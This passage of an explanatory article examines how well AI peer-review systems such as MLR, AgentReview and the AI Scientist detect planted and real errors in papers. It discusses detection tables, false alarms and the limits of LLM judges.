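The judge, OpenAI's o3, reads the review alongside the original and altered passages and decides whether the review caught the contradiction. In a trial on unaltered papers, it correctly answered "no" 99.9 percent of the time. But it recognised only 86.8 percent of the reviews that had caught a contradiction, so the results below are probably a little too low.

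Teo and colleagues tested their own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), which outlines the paper, takes detailed notes, and then writes a review. They compared it with AgentReview, the AI Scientist's reviewer, and LLM-Review, a simpler pipeline that truncates long papers.

| System | Main claim (distance 0) | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 32% | 27% | 41% |
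| MLR, one review | 61% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LLM-Review with GPT | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| AI Scientist | 11% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| AgentReview | 15% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

Most of these systems missed a reversed main claim in more than eight out of ten papers. They could still write a complete and polite review, and an LLM judge might well score it highly for tone.

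MLR's lead comes partly from its model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other systems originally used GPT models. When LLM-Review ran on Claude Sonnet 4 instead, it found 16 percent of all errors, up from 6 percent. Teo and colleagues attribute this gain to the model, but the Claude version also received the whole paper, so some of the gain may come from text the original version never saw. MLR found 28 percent with the same model, which is better evidence that careful reading helps.

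In the four-review version, an error counts as found if any of the reviews mentions it. If a single review finds 61 percent of the errors in main claims and the reviews are independent, four should find about 98 percent (1 − 0.39⁴), but they found 73 percent. Some errors are evidently much harder to find than others, and repeated reviews by the same model tend to miss the same ones. The test also doesn't penalize any extra false criticisms in the four reviews.

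Detection falls with distance, which Teo and colleagues take as a sign that distance measures severity well. It may also fall because more distant errors contradict less of the text. A paper usually repeats its main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an error in that claim conflicts with several passages. One of their distance-3 errors changes experimental settings, such as the number of steps from 2 to 5. If the original number appears nowhere else, a reviewer cannot know that it changed.

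### Errors in withdrawn papers

Planted errors may also be unnaturally easy to find. Human raters thought 34 percent of 50 sampled contradictions did not flow well from the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues therefore also used 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, and treated the authors' explanations as the correct answers.

| System | Same problem | Similar problem |
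|---|---|---|
| MLR | 16% | 26% |
| AI Scientist | 9% | 14% |
| AgentReview | 6% | 18% |
| LLM-Review | 2% | 5% |

Many of these papers are in mathematics or physics, and the systems were designed for machine learning papers, so the use of real errors only partly explains the lower scores. Length may also matter. MLR found a similar problem in 35 percent of mathematics papers with up to 10 pages, but in only 14 percent of those with 21 to 30 pages.

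The difference between the columns matters for evidence scores. One author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9. MLR's review had said that the paper did not convincingly establish Lemmas 7 and 9, particularly the complicated algorithm in Lemma 9. An editor would find this criticism useful because it points to the right place. But it does not identify the flaw, and a cautious reviewer might say the same about any difficult proof. The criticism would still earn full credit on a rubric that requires only an evidence anchor.

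### Newer tests and false alarms

LLMs also did poorly in earlier tests with planted errors or known limitations. In Xu and colleagues' *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose models tested, found only about half of the limitations that humans consider very obvious. The multi-agent system MARG found more, but its feedback lacked detail.

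In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych altered the research logic of nearly 150 full papers. As the title states, the automatic reviewers did not detect the faulty reasoning. Detecting such errors requires no outside knowledge, unlike judging a claim of novelty, because the reasoning is in the paper itself.

Current models are probably much better at finding simple errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models saturated the benchmark, so it could not distinguish between them. Making the errors harder required deleting important text, so that a reviewer had to notice that something was missing.

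A test like this needs a check for false alarms. A system that reports missing details in every paper would find many of the deletions, but it would also report many details as missing when they are present. The psychology benchmark does not measure these false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers detect errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. It uses one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Every altered copy has up to four errors: a general one, a mathematical one, a numerical one and a faulty citation. The errors range from subtle to blatant, and the three copies together cover every combination of type and severity. If a system makes the same complaint about the clean copy, it probably did not detect the planted error. Complaints about clean copies still need checking because published papers also contain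 real mistakes.

False alarms are common enough that a reviewer should not be judged only by how many errors it finds. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites false positive rates of up to 35 percent for tools that look for errors in papers. When authors tried MLR on their own manuscripts, they agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated, compared with 83 of 90 strengths. The 32 percent of weaknesses they did not agree with is not an error rate, because authors may reject fair criticism.

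Finding planted errors is also only part of a reviewer's job, since a trial report can be free of errors and still address an unimportant question. Heng Li describes a 2026 study by Brian and colleagues, who planted errors in clinical trial reports and compared who found more of them. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that this has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences.

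### The right table and the wrong conclusion

A criticism can cite a table precisely and still be false. Here is an invented criticism of SqueezeLLM: "The main results table gives a perplexity of 7.75 for the 3-bit model and 7.56 when the outliers and most sensitive weights are stored separately. Separate storage therefore makes the model worse." Lower perplexity is better, so these figures show that separate storage improves the model.

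The criticism cites the right table and reports both numbers correctly, but lower perplexity is better, so the separate storage *helps*. A judge that checks the numbers against the table could still accept the criticism, because they match. To reject it, the judge also has to interpret the numbers correctly.

Judging some criticisms also requires knowledge of the field. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer criticised a battery paper for reporting efficiencies above 100 percent. Both scientists rated the criticism as not significant, because values slightly above 100 percent are a well-understood measurement artefact in that field. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, rated it as significant.
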